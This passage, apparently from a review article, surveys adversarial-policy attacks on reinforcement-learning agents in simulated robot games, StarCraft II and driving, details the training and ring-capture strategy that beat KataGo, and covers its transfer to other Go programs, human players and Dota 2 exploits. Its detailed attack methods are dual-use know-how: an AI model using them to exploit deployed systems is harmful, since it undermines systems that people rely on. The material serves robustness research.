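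The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues averaged over eight training runs, while the 86% comes from the best of five. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's sensitivity to its random starting point. The best run is a fair measure of the danger, because an attacker needs only one good adversary. The average is a better measure of how reliably the method works, and the average adversary was hardly better than the normal blocker's 47%.

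Later papers report gains over their own reruns of earlier attacks, so a new method can beat "the state of the art" with a win rate below the original 86%.

### What extra information gains the attacker

Most of the follow-up work gives the attacker more information about the victim. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the victim's observations as well as its actions, reasoning that both players observe the same environment. They use these records to train one network to imitate the victim and another to predict its next observation. The adversary gets extra credit for moves that should change the victim's next action a lot but its observation only a little. This credit has more weight when the victim's choice seems to depend heavily on what the adversary is doing.

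On average, this raised the win rate from about 50% to 60% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 90% to 100% in a simulated game of Pong. The attack also took 11 million steps rather than 20 million to win half its games of You Shall Not Pass. When Wu and colleagues replaced their imitation with the victim's real network, the results barely changed. So in these two games, having the victim's weights would have given this attack almost no advantage over watching the victim play.

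Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, turn to games that aren't quite zero-sum, because a draw may penalise both players, or because players earn points along the way for things like collecting resources. They train the adversary to maximise a difference,

V_α(s) − V_ν(s)

where V_α is the total reward the adversary can expect from state s onwards, and V_ν is the victim's. The attacker never sees the victim's observations or its network but must know the rewards it receives. Because the victim is frozen, V_ν depends only on the state and on how the adversary plays, so the attacker can estimate it from those rewards.

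The gain was largest in the strategy game StarCraft II, where an adversary can earn plenty of intermediate rewards without harming the victim. Adversaries trained with the new method won 98% of games, compared with 31% for those trained with Gleave and colleagues' method. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods should perform equally well in a strictly zero-sum game. The training curves run to about 35 million steps in the robot games and about a million in StarCraft II.

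Gong and colleagues keep the assumption of known rewards and use the estimate of V_ν in another way. A network that predicts how well the victim will do has to pick out the features of a situation that matter to the victim, and these features appear in the network's last hidden layer, φ(s). The adversary receives a curiosity bonus for reaching states where these features are unfamiliar:

e = ‖ĝ(φ(s)) − g(φ(s))‖²

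Here g is a network with fixed random weights, and ĝ is a network trained to predict g's output. The prediction error is large for new kinds of state and falls as ĝ trains on more states of that kind, so the bonus shrinks too.

Gong and colleagues compared this with their own rerun of Guo and colleagues' attack, using the same amount of training for both (20 million steps in the robot games). The figures are average win rates.

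| Game | Guo and colleagues' method | Gong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 43% | 46% |
| Sumo Ants | 5% | 4% |
| Run To Goal Ants | 3% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% |

The average gain is 7.3 percentage points, but more than half of it comes from Run To Goal Ants, a race between two four-legged robots. Curiosity alone, without the information about the victim, reached 10% in that game. The result also qualifies the finding about dimensions, because it shows that victims that observe less of their opponent are harder to attack but not immune.

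Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, improve the search under stricter access, where the attacker sees the state of the game and who won but not the victim's rewards. They argue that earlier adversaries explored badly because they only added random noise to their actions. Their adversary maximizes J + τ · J_I, where J is its success against the victim, J_I rewards exploration and τ sets the balance between them. They tried four versions of J_I, including one that favors covering many states and another that favors departing from the adversary's past behavior.

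The best version won 83.91% of games in You Shall Not Pass, more than Gleave and colleagues' method won in the same tests. This suggests that poor exploration, rather than lack of information, limited the original attack, at least in that game.

### Adversaries that win by other means

The adversary that Zheng and colleagues trained learned to intercept the runner and knock it down, as a blocker is supposed to do, rather than lie on the floor. A high win rate against one victim doesn't show that an adversary is misleading it. As attacks have become stronger, the masking test has given less consistent results.

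Guo and colleagues repeated that test on five games. Against adversaries trained with Gleave and colleagues' method, masking raised the share of games in which the victim avoided defeat from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. The small change in Sumo Humans makes sense if kneeling in a stable position is partly a sound physical tactic.

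In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues kept the rule that a fall without contact counts as a draw, and their adversary learned to throw itself to the ground. It won few games but avoided defeat in about 88%. Masking had no effect, because the adversary was exploiting the rules and not the victim's observations. Guo and colleagues found that adversaries that exploit the rules also work better against other victims than adversaries that rely on strange postures. Every victim plays under the same flawed rules, while the effect of a misleading posture depends on how a particular network learned.

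The StarCraft II results are harder to interpret. Against Guo and colleagues' adversary, the victim avoided defeat in 2% of games normally and 24% when masked. The masked victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the weaker adversary from Gleave and colleagues' method, so masking alone doesn't cripple it. Guo and colleagues take these results as a sign that their attack exploits the victim more effectively, but an adversary that had simply become better than the victim at StarCraft II would produce much the same numbers.

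Gong and colleagues conclude from their masking tests that their adversaries succeed by manipulating what the victim observes. Their results for Kick and Defend support this, since hiding the adversary from the victim raised the victim's rate of avoiding defeat from 16% to 90%. In You Shall Not Pass, the same change raised it only from 18% to 40%, so the adversary still won 60% of games against a runner that couldn't see it. Misleading observations can't explain those wins, but perhaps the runner was tripping over the adversary.

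The original explanation therefore holds up well for the original adversaries in two of the games. It doesn't apply to every adversary trained the same way, because the training rewards any win, however the adversary achieves it.

### Bystanders and teams

All of these adversaries are opponents in the victim's own game, but more recent work doesn't require that. Peng and colleagues trained bystanders that don't need to see the whole environment, because a network with memory uses the part they can observe to estimate how much harm they are doing.

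In StarCraft II, the bystanders cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four maps. In simulated driving, the reduction was 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The attack was more effective when there were more bystanders and when the victims' task was harder.

On one map, this way of estimating harm needed 2 million training episodes, while a conventional reward needed 18 million. An episode is a whole game, so even 2 million episodes almost certainly involve far more play than the 20 million time steps Gleave and colleagues used. Indirect influence seems to take a lot of training to learn. The method's advantage varied, since on another map both rewards led to the same 90% drop.

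Most attacks on cooperating teams have returned to altering inputs, so they are not strictly adversarial policies, but they face the same problem of limited access. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, the attacker records what the team members observe and do, and trains models to imitate them, which it can then use to plan its attack. Andam and colleagues designed their attack for cases where the attacker has too little information to train such models.

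### Weak victims in simulated worlds

None of the robot victims plays anywhere near human level. The median kicker won at most 20% of its penalties against the best normal goalie, and the wrestler topples over while tackling a kneeling opponent. These networks may simply have learned their games badly, in which case better training might remove the weakness. The robot experiments can't settle this, and testing it requires an attack on a superhuman player.

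The simulations were also unusually convenient for the attacker. Gleave and colleagues list among their limitations that they used a single family of games, that every victim was trained by self-play, and that the adversary's actions affect the victim's observations in a simple way. When the adversary bends a knee, the victim's network receives the knee's exact new position. A physical robot would have to estimate that position from cameras or other sensors, with delays and errors, so a posture that depends on precise values might not work against it.

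Later work added StarCraft II and simulated driving, but all of these games are simulations, so the attacker could restart after a failure as often as training required. Someone attacking a real vehicle could not practice on it millions of times, and would have to train in a simulator and rely on the victim behaving the same way on the road.

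## How KataGo, a superhuman Go program, was beaten

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far above human level, learned from games against an opponent that was always trying to win, and looks many moves ahead. It also loses nothing until it picks a bad move, unlike a robot, which can be toppled by a slight change in the force on a joint. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks but still describes KataGo as a current state-of-the-art open-source program.

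The project began with a board position constructed by Michael Dennis, a member of the team. Black can always win from this position by answering each threat in the obvious way, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. The position looks nothing like a real game, however, and KataGo might never let an opponent reach it. To beat KataGo in normal play, the team needed an adversary that could start from an empty board and steer the game to a position KataGo misjudged.

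### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted the self-play procedure that had produced KataGo, in which the moves of both sides become training examples. In their version, which they call *victim-play*, the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, it would be learning to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also needed a different search from KataGo's. KataGo searches as if its opponent were another KataGo, which is correct in self-play. An adversary that searched this way would plan against a copy of itself, and KataGo would rarely reply as planned.

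The attack uses gray-box access to simulate the victim's moves in the search tree. Whenever it is the victim's turn, the adversary gives the position to KataGo's network and draws a reply from the probabilities it returns. At its own turns, the adversary uses the same formula as KataGo's search, but takes the move probabilities P from its own network. The average value V and the position count S also leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there.

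Sampling KataGo's replies from its network's raw probabilities models KataGo almost exactly when it doesn't search, but underestimates its strength when it does. An exact model would run KataGo's whole search every time KataGo's turn came up in the adversary's search tree. This would multiply the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search, or about 4,000 times for a victim with 4,096 visits. The team trained both of its main adversaries with the simpler model and used the exact one only for a few tests.

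The rules of the attack required the adversary's network to start from random weights. Wang and colleagues also saw this as an advantage, because a network that already played well might have habits that kept it from trying strange moves, and training might simply make it better at Go.

A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it learns little from the results. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end, and the network can learn these from lost games.

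The team also trained the adversary on a curriculum. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough. After it reached the strongest network, the team increased the victim's search. Timbers and colleagues had also increased their victim's search in stages, but they didn't vary its network.

### Getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, also playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of running one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train that network. It played about 92,000 training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

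The adversary takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo have almost everything else. It also places some weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the weak stones still on the board, so under the Tromp–Taylor rules the empty points around them count for nobody. KataGo scores little more than its stones, while the adversary scores its whole corner.

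In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. For nearly the same positions, the adversary's network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games. So a neural network can evaluate these positions accurately. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's didn't because such games hardly ever arise in self-play.

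Many Go players were unimpressed. A commenter in the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* objected that the attack abuses technicalities of computer scoring, and that KataGo would have won under the rules people use. KataGo may have passed as a human would out of politeness when the game is obviously won.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and the rules used in these matches were the most common in its training, though they made up at most about 20% of it. This answers the claim that KataGo was playing a different game. The objection still matters in practice, because nobody could have beaten KataGo this way in an ordinary game between people and programs.

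The attack also weakened as KataGo searched more. At just 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Modeling KataGo's search exactly raised it back to 88%, but even with that model the win rate dropped to 8% at 16 visits, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

Much simpler opponents could sometimes exploit the same tendency. One that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network playing without search, usually because of the 6.5-point bonus for moving second. An older KataGo network, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random.

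### A rule against early passing

The team then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, the area it would keep even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. The first adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched program in one test, which confirmed that passing had caused KataGo's earlier losses.

The patch probably made KataGo a little weaker. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. Both results are more than two standard deviations below an even score, though Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong. The patched version is also tiresome for human opponents because it keeps playing long after the game is decided.

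The rule also created a new weakness. In Go, a *seki* is a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass eventually runs out of other moves and has to play there. The team trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

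The patch was meant partly to keep later adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick, according to the project page *Pass attack*. With the patch in place, the team repeated the attack from random weights, and the new adversary played completely differently.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The new adversary first places a few stones that look doomed. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly builds a second ring of its own stones around KataGo's. KataGo's ring now has enemy stones both inside and outside it, and the adversary can capture the whole ring by filling its last liberties.

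The encirclement is visible on the board and takes dozens of moves. For most of that time KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by connecting it to other stones or capturing part of the encirclement, but it plays elsewhere until rescue is impossible. Capturing the ring gives the adversary those stones and the space they occupied, and saves its own stones inside the ring, which had looked dead. This usually decides the game.

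Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, went through one of these games move by move in *Game analysis*. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo, as Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have had a large advantage in that position. On move 20 the adversary started a square of four stones that any normal player would consider dead. At move 74 it began the encirclement, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that Pelrine thinks a player with only a few months' experience might find. The game lasted another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

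The adversary developed this strategy gradually. Pelrine looked at games from different stages of its training and found no clear plan in the earliest wins. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning by getting KataGo to build one huge group that was short of liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. This worked against KataGo without search, but almost never with 4,096 visits. Rings became the usual target at around 270 million steps, but the adversary didn't regularly beat victims that searched until nearly 500 million. By then, the traps took more moves to play out and were harder for a search to detect.

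### Win rates and cost

The adversary examined 600 positions before each of its moves in these matches against the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched version it had trained on when that version played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it played with 4,096 visits. The adversary also beat the original program, so it wasn't relying on a side effect of the patch.

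The adversary's wins are rarely close. The project page *Cyclic attack* includes eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the KataGo network it attacked took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computation. An earlier version used 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

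The difference was even larger in number of games, with the adversary training on less than 2% as many as KataGo. The later games took a lot of compute because the victim searched up to 131,072 positions before each move, and the attacker has to run the victim's search as well as its own. The whole run would have taken about six years on a single V100. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a research group with a cluster could easily do it.

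### How far search protects KataGo

With unlimited search, KataGo could follow every line of play to the end and would never make a mistake, so some amount of search must defeat the attack. More search does help, but the win rates suggest that the amount needed is far more than is practical.

With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 72%, but not the fall from 97.3%. The result at ten million visits may slightly understate KataGo's strength. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the team ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes a program play somewhat worse than it would using one thread with the same number of visits.

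The fall in the adversary's win rate as KataGo searches more doesn't by itself show that KataGo judges the rings better. With more search, KataGo might just build fewer of them, and the adversary's model of its replies also gets worse. To test its judgment more directly, Pelrine chose ten positions from lost games where KataGo had its last chance to win, and the team reran the search with more visits. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits. With 500,000, it preferred a winning move in eight.

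The adversary partly made up for this. In the games it won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it happened. When a later version of the adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues think that training against victims with more search taught the adversary to prefer deeper traps.

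They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the attack while using a million visits, and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, around 100 times the search used in typical tournaments between Go programs. It chose a losing move in all five. This rules out search as a complete defence on any hardware now available. The test doesn't measure how KataGo would do in a whole game with that much search, because the positions came from games where the attack had already worked.

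Search fails in this way because it relies on the same network that makes the mistake. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* that the search takes a long time to try the right move if the network gives it a low probability. Once the search tries the move, a few visits are enough if the network evaluates the resulting position as good. If the network also misevaluates that position and the ones after it, even ten million visits may not be enough.

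Suppose the adversary needs four more moves to complete the capture, and KataGo's network rates each of them so low that the search tries it on only one visit in 200. Even if the search always chose the KataGo replies that lead to the capture, only one visit in 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, would reach it. This is a rough estimate, because a real search visits a move more often once it finds that the move is dangerous, but it shows how a search with an enormous number of visits can still miss a trap a few moves deep.

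The adversary gains little from looking ahead. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more search didn't help. Its advantage seems to come from what its network has learned about KataGo.

### Losing to beginners

Tony Wang, the lead author and a Go novice, played each adversary twice. According to the project page *Human games*, he beat the ring-capturing adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. The team also put the ring-capturing adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

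The results are therefore non-transitive: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary that beats KataGo.

The test wasn't entirely fair to the adversary, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies even though its opponent was a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have changed much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. The fully trained adversary was much less successful against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks than against the strongest one.

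Pelrine noticed the same pattern midway through training and attributes it to the many unnecessary defensive moves the weak network played when it was far ahead, some of which happened to save the group under attack. Learning to skip such moves, which usually waste a turn, made KataGo better at Go but also easier to exploit in this case.

Scientific American quotes David Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

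### What KataGo's network gets wrong

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and then the estimate collapses, often just one move before the capture. In other games it swings back and forth. *Game analysis* describes one such game, in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits, estimated its chance at 91% at move 248 and under 1% at move 250. The estimate was back above 99% by move 254, fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

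To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one in which KataGo's stones formed a complete ring and one in which changing or moving one or two stones had broken it. The change did not affect the best move, which groups would survive or who was winning, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

KataGo's network processes the board in about 40 layers. In the network examined, each layer has 256 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Through layer 25, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board.

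The same channels stood out when the team gave one ring position to both the network it had attacked and a later one that had trained on such positions. The channels showed nothing unusual in a pair of positions that both had an already broken ring. The difference was fainter but still visible when the ring was complete and not in danger.

These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may not be the source of the mistake. Across whole layers, the later network already began to diverge from the older ones at around layer 21. The comparisons also cover only a few positions, and the team did not report changing the channels to see whether KataGo would then defend its ring.

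### Counting around a loop

David Wu attributes KataGo's defeat to a shortcut the network learned for judging groups, which works on almost every shape except a large ring. He explains this most fully in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack.

KataGo has a *convolutional* network, in which each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves across the board one step per layer. Wu thinks the network uses this process to add up a group's liberties. For example, if the network has counted three liberties to the east of a stone, and the stone has one of its own, the network passes a count of four to the west.

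This works for a group that branches like a tree, because the count starts at the ends of the branches, but a ring has no ends. Suppose a ring has five liberties. After a message travels once around the ring, its count is five. After a second lap the count is ten, because the message doesn't record which liberties it has already counted, and the ring looks much safer than it is.

The correct rule is to count each empty point next to the group once. This is harder for a network to learn because it requires remembering which points have already been counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which code for exploring a graph works on trees but fails on loops because the programmer forgot to mark the nodes already visited.

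KataGo rarely needed the harder rule. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them whole. Consistent with this account, the adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

The essay expresses doubt that this is the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu answered that those problems contain no large loop. When he edited the failing positions to break the loop, the error disappeared, even if he kept the inner stones surrounded. It didn't matter whether the loop's liberties were mostly inside or outside.

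In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread, RobertJasiek raised a more basic objection, asking how anyone could know what rule the network had learned without reverse-engineering it. Wu agreed that his account was "not proven" but gave evidence for it. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could watch its prediction for a group change as he added or removed single stones. The large errors appeared when a connection closed the loop, but not after other changes. Years earlier, he had also trained networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. Those networks rated stones near a group's eyes as safe, but not more distant stones in the same group, as one would expect if the information travels stone by stone.

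This is good evidence that the loop causes the error, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is double counting. KataGo's network also receives some liberty counts as input, so the error can't come simply from not knowing how many liberties a group has. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes the shortcut more loosely, as walking along the group in every direction and counting eyes or liberties. A mistake about whether the group can live would fit that description even if the raw count were correct. Wu is more than 70% confident that the general idea is right.

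He was less sure how much depends on the convolutional design, and said that a different kind of network might do better or worse. The team behind the attack later tried one, and *Vision transformer* reports that it was also vulnerable to the ring strategy. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause. The shortage of large rings in self-play could still be part of the explanation.

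The misjudgement was already known. In the thread that RobertJasiek started, Wu dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021, when he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, and found that they made the same errors as KataGo. Other weaknesses of Go programs had come up often enough in ordinary play for him to deal with them. For example, programs misread *ladders*, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early, so he added code that works them out for the network. Large rings, by contrast, were so rare that a notable one in professional play was usually news.

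Wang and colleagues learned of the problem only after their adversary had found it. As far as they know, nobody had exploited it in the years that professionals and amateurs had been using KataGo. But their adversary, which was trained specifically to beat KataGo, could produce these rings in game after game.

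## Attacks that reached systems in public use

The robot and KataGo adversaries learned by playing without limit against a private copy of the victim. Operators of public systems rarely allow that, so an attacker usually has to prepare the attack elsewhere.

The simplest way to attack a system in public use is *direct transfer*, which means training an adversary against one system and using it unchanged on another. If no similar system is available, the attacker can build a *substitute*, a model trained to imitate the target's outputs, and train the adversary against that. A person can also study how a trained adversary wins and then use its strategy by hand.

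An attack trained against one system works on another only if both share the weakness the attack exploits. For example, always playing paper beats a rock-paper-scissors bot that favors rock but loses to one that favors scissors. An attack is more likely to transfer when both systems have the weakness for the same reason, such as a gap in the kinds of games they trained on.

### From KataGo to other Go programs

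Wang and colleagues tried their ring-capturing adversary, without further training, on two other Go programs. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. With this much search, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so the team expected both to be superhuman.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true win rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1.5% to 8% against ELF OpenGo, so the results don't show which program is more vulnerable.

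These rates are far below the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits. This is probably partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it planned for moves that its new opponents didn't make. The low rates therefore measure how well this particular adversary works against opponents it wasn't trained on. They are weak evidence of how often an adversary would beat Leela Zero if it were trained against that program.

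A low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If games are independent and the attacker has a 6.1% chance of winning each one, the chance of winning at least one in 20 is 72%. At 3.5% per game, it is 51%. Losing a game on a Go server has almost no consequences, but an attacker can't rely on repetition when each attempt risks arrest or a car crash.

Transfer can fail even between versions of the same program. The passing adversary first trained against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's development, then switched to the newest network. For much of its training, it beat both more than 90% of the time. As it specialised in the newer network, its win rate against the older, weaker one fell to about 22%. When the team trained separate adversaries against these two networks, each did better against the network it had trained against.

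The ring strategy carried over better, working against both of these networks, though not against a much earlier one.

### A strategy that people could learn

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, with no help from a computer while playing. *Human games* and the paper give these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
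| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 games |
| JBXKata005 | Ordinary games on the KGS server | Won 14 of 15 games |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won with each handicap |

In the first game, KataGo used a new network that David Wu had trained for a tournament. The team expected it to be at least as strong as the network the adversary had trained against. JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the one ordinary game Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring but had given up too much of the rest of the board.

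In the nine-stone game, the bot's extra stones meant that it had Pelrine's bait surrounded from the beginning. By move 141 he had encircled the bot's ring, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved it or captured some of the stones around it. The bot did neither and resigned at move 227.

Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary he had learned from did. The comparison isn't exact, because nine of his games were against a version that searched about a tenth as much as the one the adversary played, but he also won at 100,000 visits. Unlike the adversary, he knew what he was trying to achieve, so he could adjust when Leela Zero didn't reply as KataGo would have. He could also play the rest of the board well, while the adversary gives most of it away.

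Finding the strategy required 2,223 GPU-days and the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but a person with some skill at Go can use it after studying a few published game records. People can't learn a comparable strategy from the robot adversaries, because those adversaries' success seems to depend on particular joint positions.

Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so an outside player cannot download the network and practise on it privately. The report doesn't say how many games people played, so the wins show that the weakness is widespread but not how reliably a person can exploit it in each program.

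### Ke Jie's advice: play like a fool

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017. In August 2026 he told livestream viewers that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be idiots. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), he explained that researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and people then found they could copy the weak one. He said the player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly dies. Ke added that this works even after giving the program nine stones, and that it relies on a bug rather than real strength.

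Ke's description closely matches the ring attack, including the nine stones, although the post doesn't include the attack's name or any games in which he used it. The post is good evidence that the weakness has become common knowledge among top players, but it isn't a new test of current programs.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the bug. Nobody can check this against the AlphaGo he played. There is some support for the claim, since David Wu found the same misjudgement in several programs trained in a similar way, but Ke might not have won even if AlphaGo shared it.

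Wang and colleagues found that simple opponents sometimes beat KataGo when it didn't search, but had little success once it examined even four positions per move, so playing badly is not enough on its own. The adversary's moves look foolish, but they set up a ring of stones.

### Shin Jin-seo's win with two stones

A month before Ke's remarks, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. Pelrine had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat it. In the South Korean newspaper report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes that he had a two-stone handicap.

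The conditions favored Shin in other ways too. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. It values the two stones at about 17 points.

Shin lost the first game. In 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he says that KataGo's unexpected opening took only two moves to ruin everything he had prepared. A slightly inaccurate move 90 then forced him to try to kill a group in the centre, and he failed. He won the second game by 4.5 points after choosing a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

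Shin played the third game in the same cautious style. A second report on Phoenix (凤凰网), *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), describes a game with little fighting, in which Shin started 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. KataGo therefore outplayed him by about seven points, which was not enough to overcome the handicap.

This plan would make sense against any stronger opponent and doesn't depend on a flaw in KataGo. It is almost the opposite of the ring attack, which needs a large, complicated fight. None of the match reports describes Shin capturing a ring, so there is no sign that he used the exploit.

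The best human player needed a two-stone head start to win a short match by playing well. Pelrine, who is not a top professional, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won. The two programs ran under different conditions, and three games are too few to measure KataGo's strength precisely, but ordinary skill cannot explain a gap this large between the handicaps.

The two approaches also require different attitudes to the machine. Shin trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 羊城晚报 reports that 37.5% of his moves match the program's recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5%. In its account of the second game, the newspaper says that when a program leaves one of its unsettled groups alone, human players almost always assume it has an answer ready. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is wrong in a ring position, where KataGo leaves the group alone because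 it hasn't detected the danger. Players' deference to the program may help explain why professionals used KataGo for years without anyone exploiting the weakness.

### Public games against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

People have also found weaknesses in strong game-playing systems without learning from a trained adversary. OpenAI started with a one-on-one version of Dota 2, an online strategy game normally played by two teams of five, and trained a bot for it mainly by self-play.

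*More on Dota 2* (2017) describes games OpenAI's bot played at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, and in the days before it. The bot beat several leading professionals, including the top one-on-one player, Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. People at the event then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, and OpenAI encouraged them to win any way they could.

The successful players used three methods:

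- *Creep pulling.* Computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march across the map in waves. A player can get the enemy's creeps to chase them, and repeat this until dozens are following. The bot's defensive tower eventually falls.
- *An early speed advantage.* Two cheap items make a player faster than the bot at the start of the game, which allows a quick first kill. The player then needs only one more.
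- *Accurate early attacks.* A player who lands three to five spells in quick succession can kill the bot before either side has gained a level.

Creep pulling is the closest of these methods to an adversarial policy. It would be a strange way to play against a person, and it wins by taking the bot into a situation far from its training. The last method takes a lot of skill, and OpenAI credits it to several highly rated players, so it may be closer to outplaying the bot in the opening.

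The bot had lost an earlier game to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early. During training, the bot and its opponents could buy only the item combinations on a list that OpenAI had chosen, and Pajkatt's combination wasn't on it. OpenAI added the combination and continued training. Self-play couldn't have corrected this weakness on its own, because no training opponent could exploit it.

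Self-play corrected a weakness that appeared when the bot played copies of itself. One version deliberately lost health in the first minutes to tempt its opponent into attacking. Further training taught the bot to counter the trick.

OpenAI thought it could fix the exploits found at the event the same way it had fixed Pajkatt's, but for the five-player game the company wanted a system that could cope with situations it had never seen.

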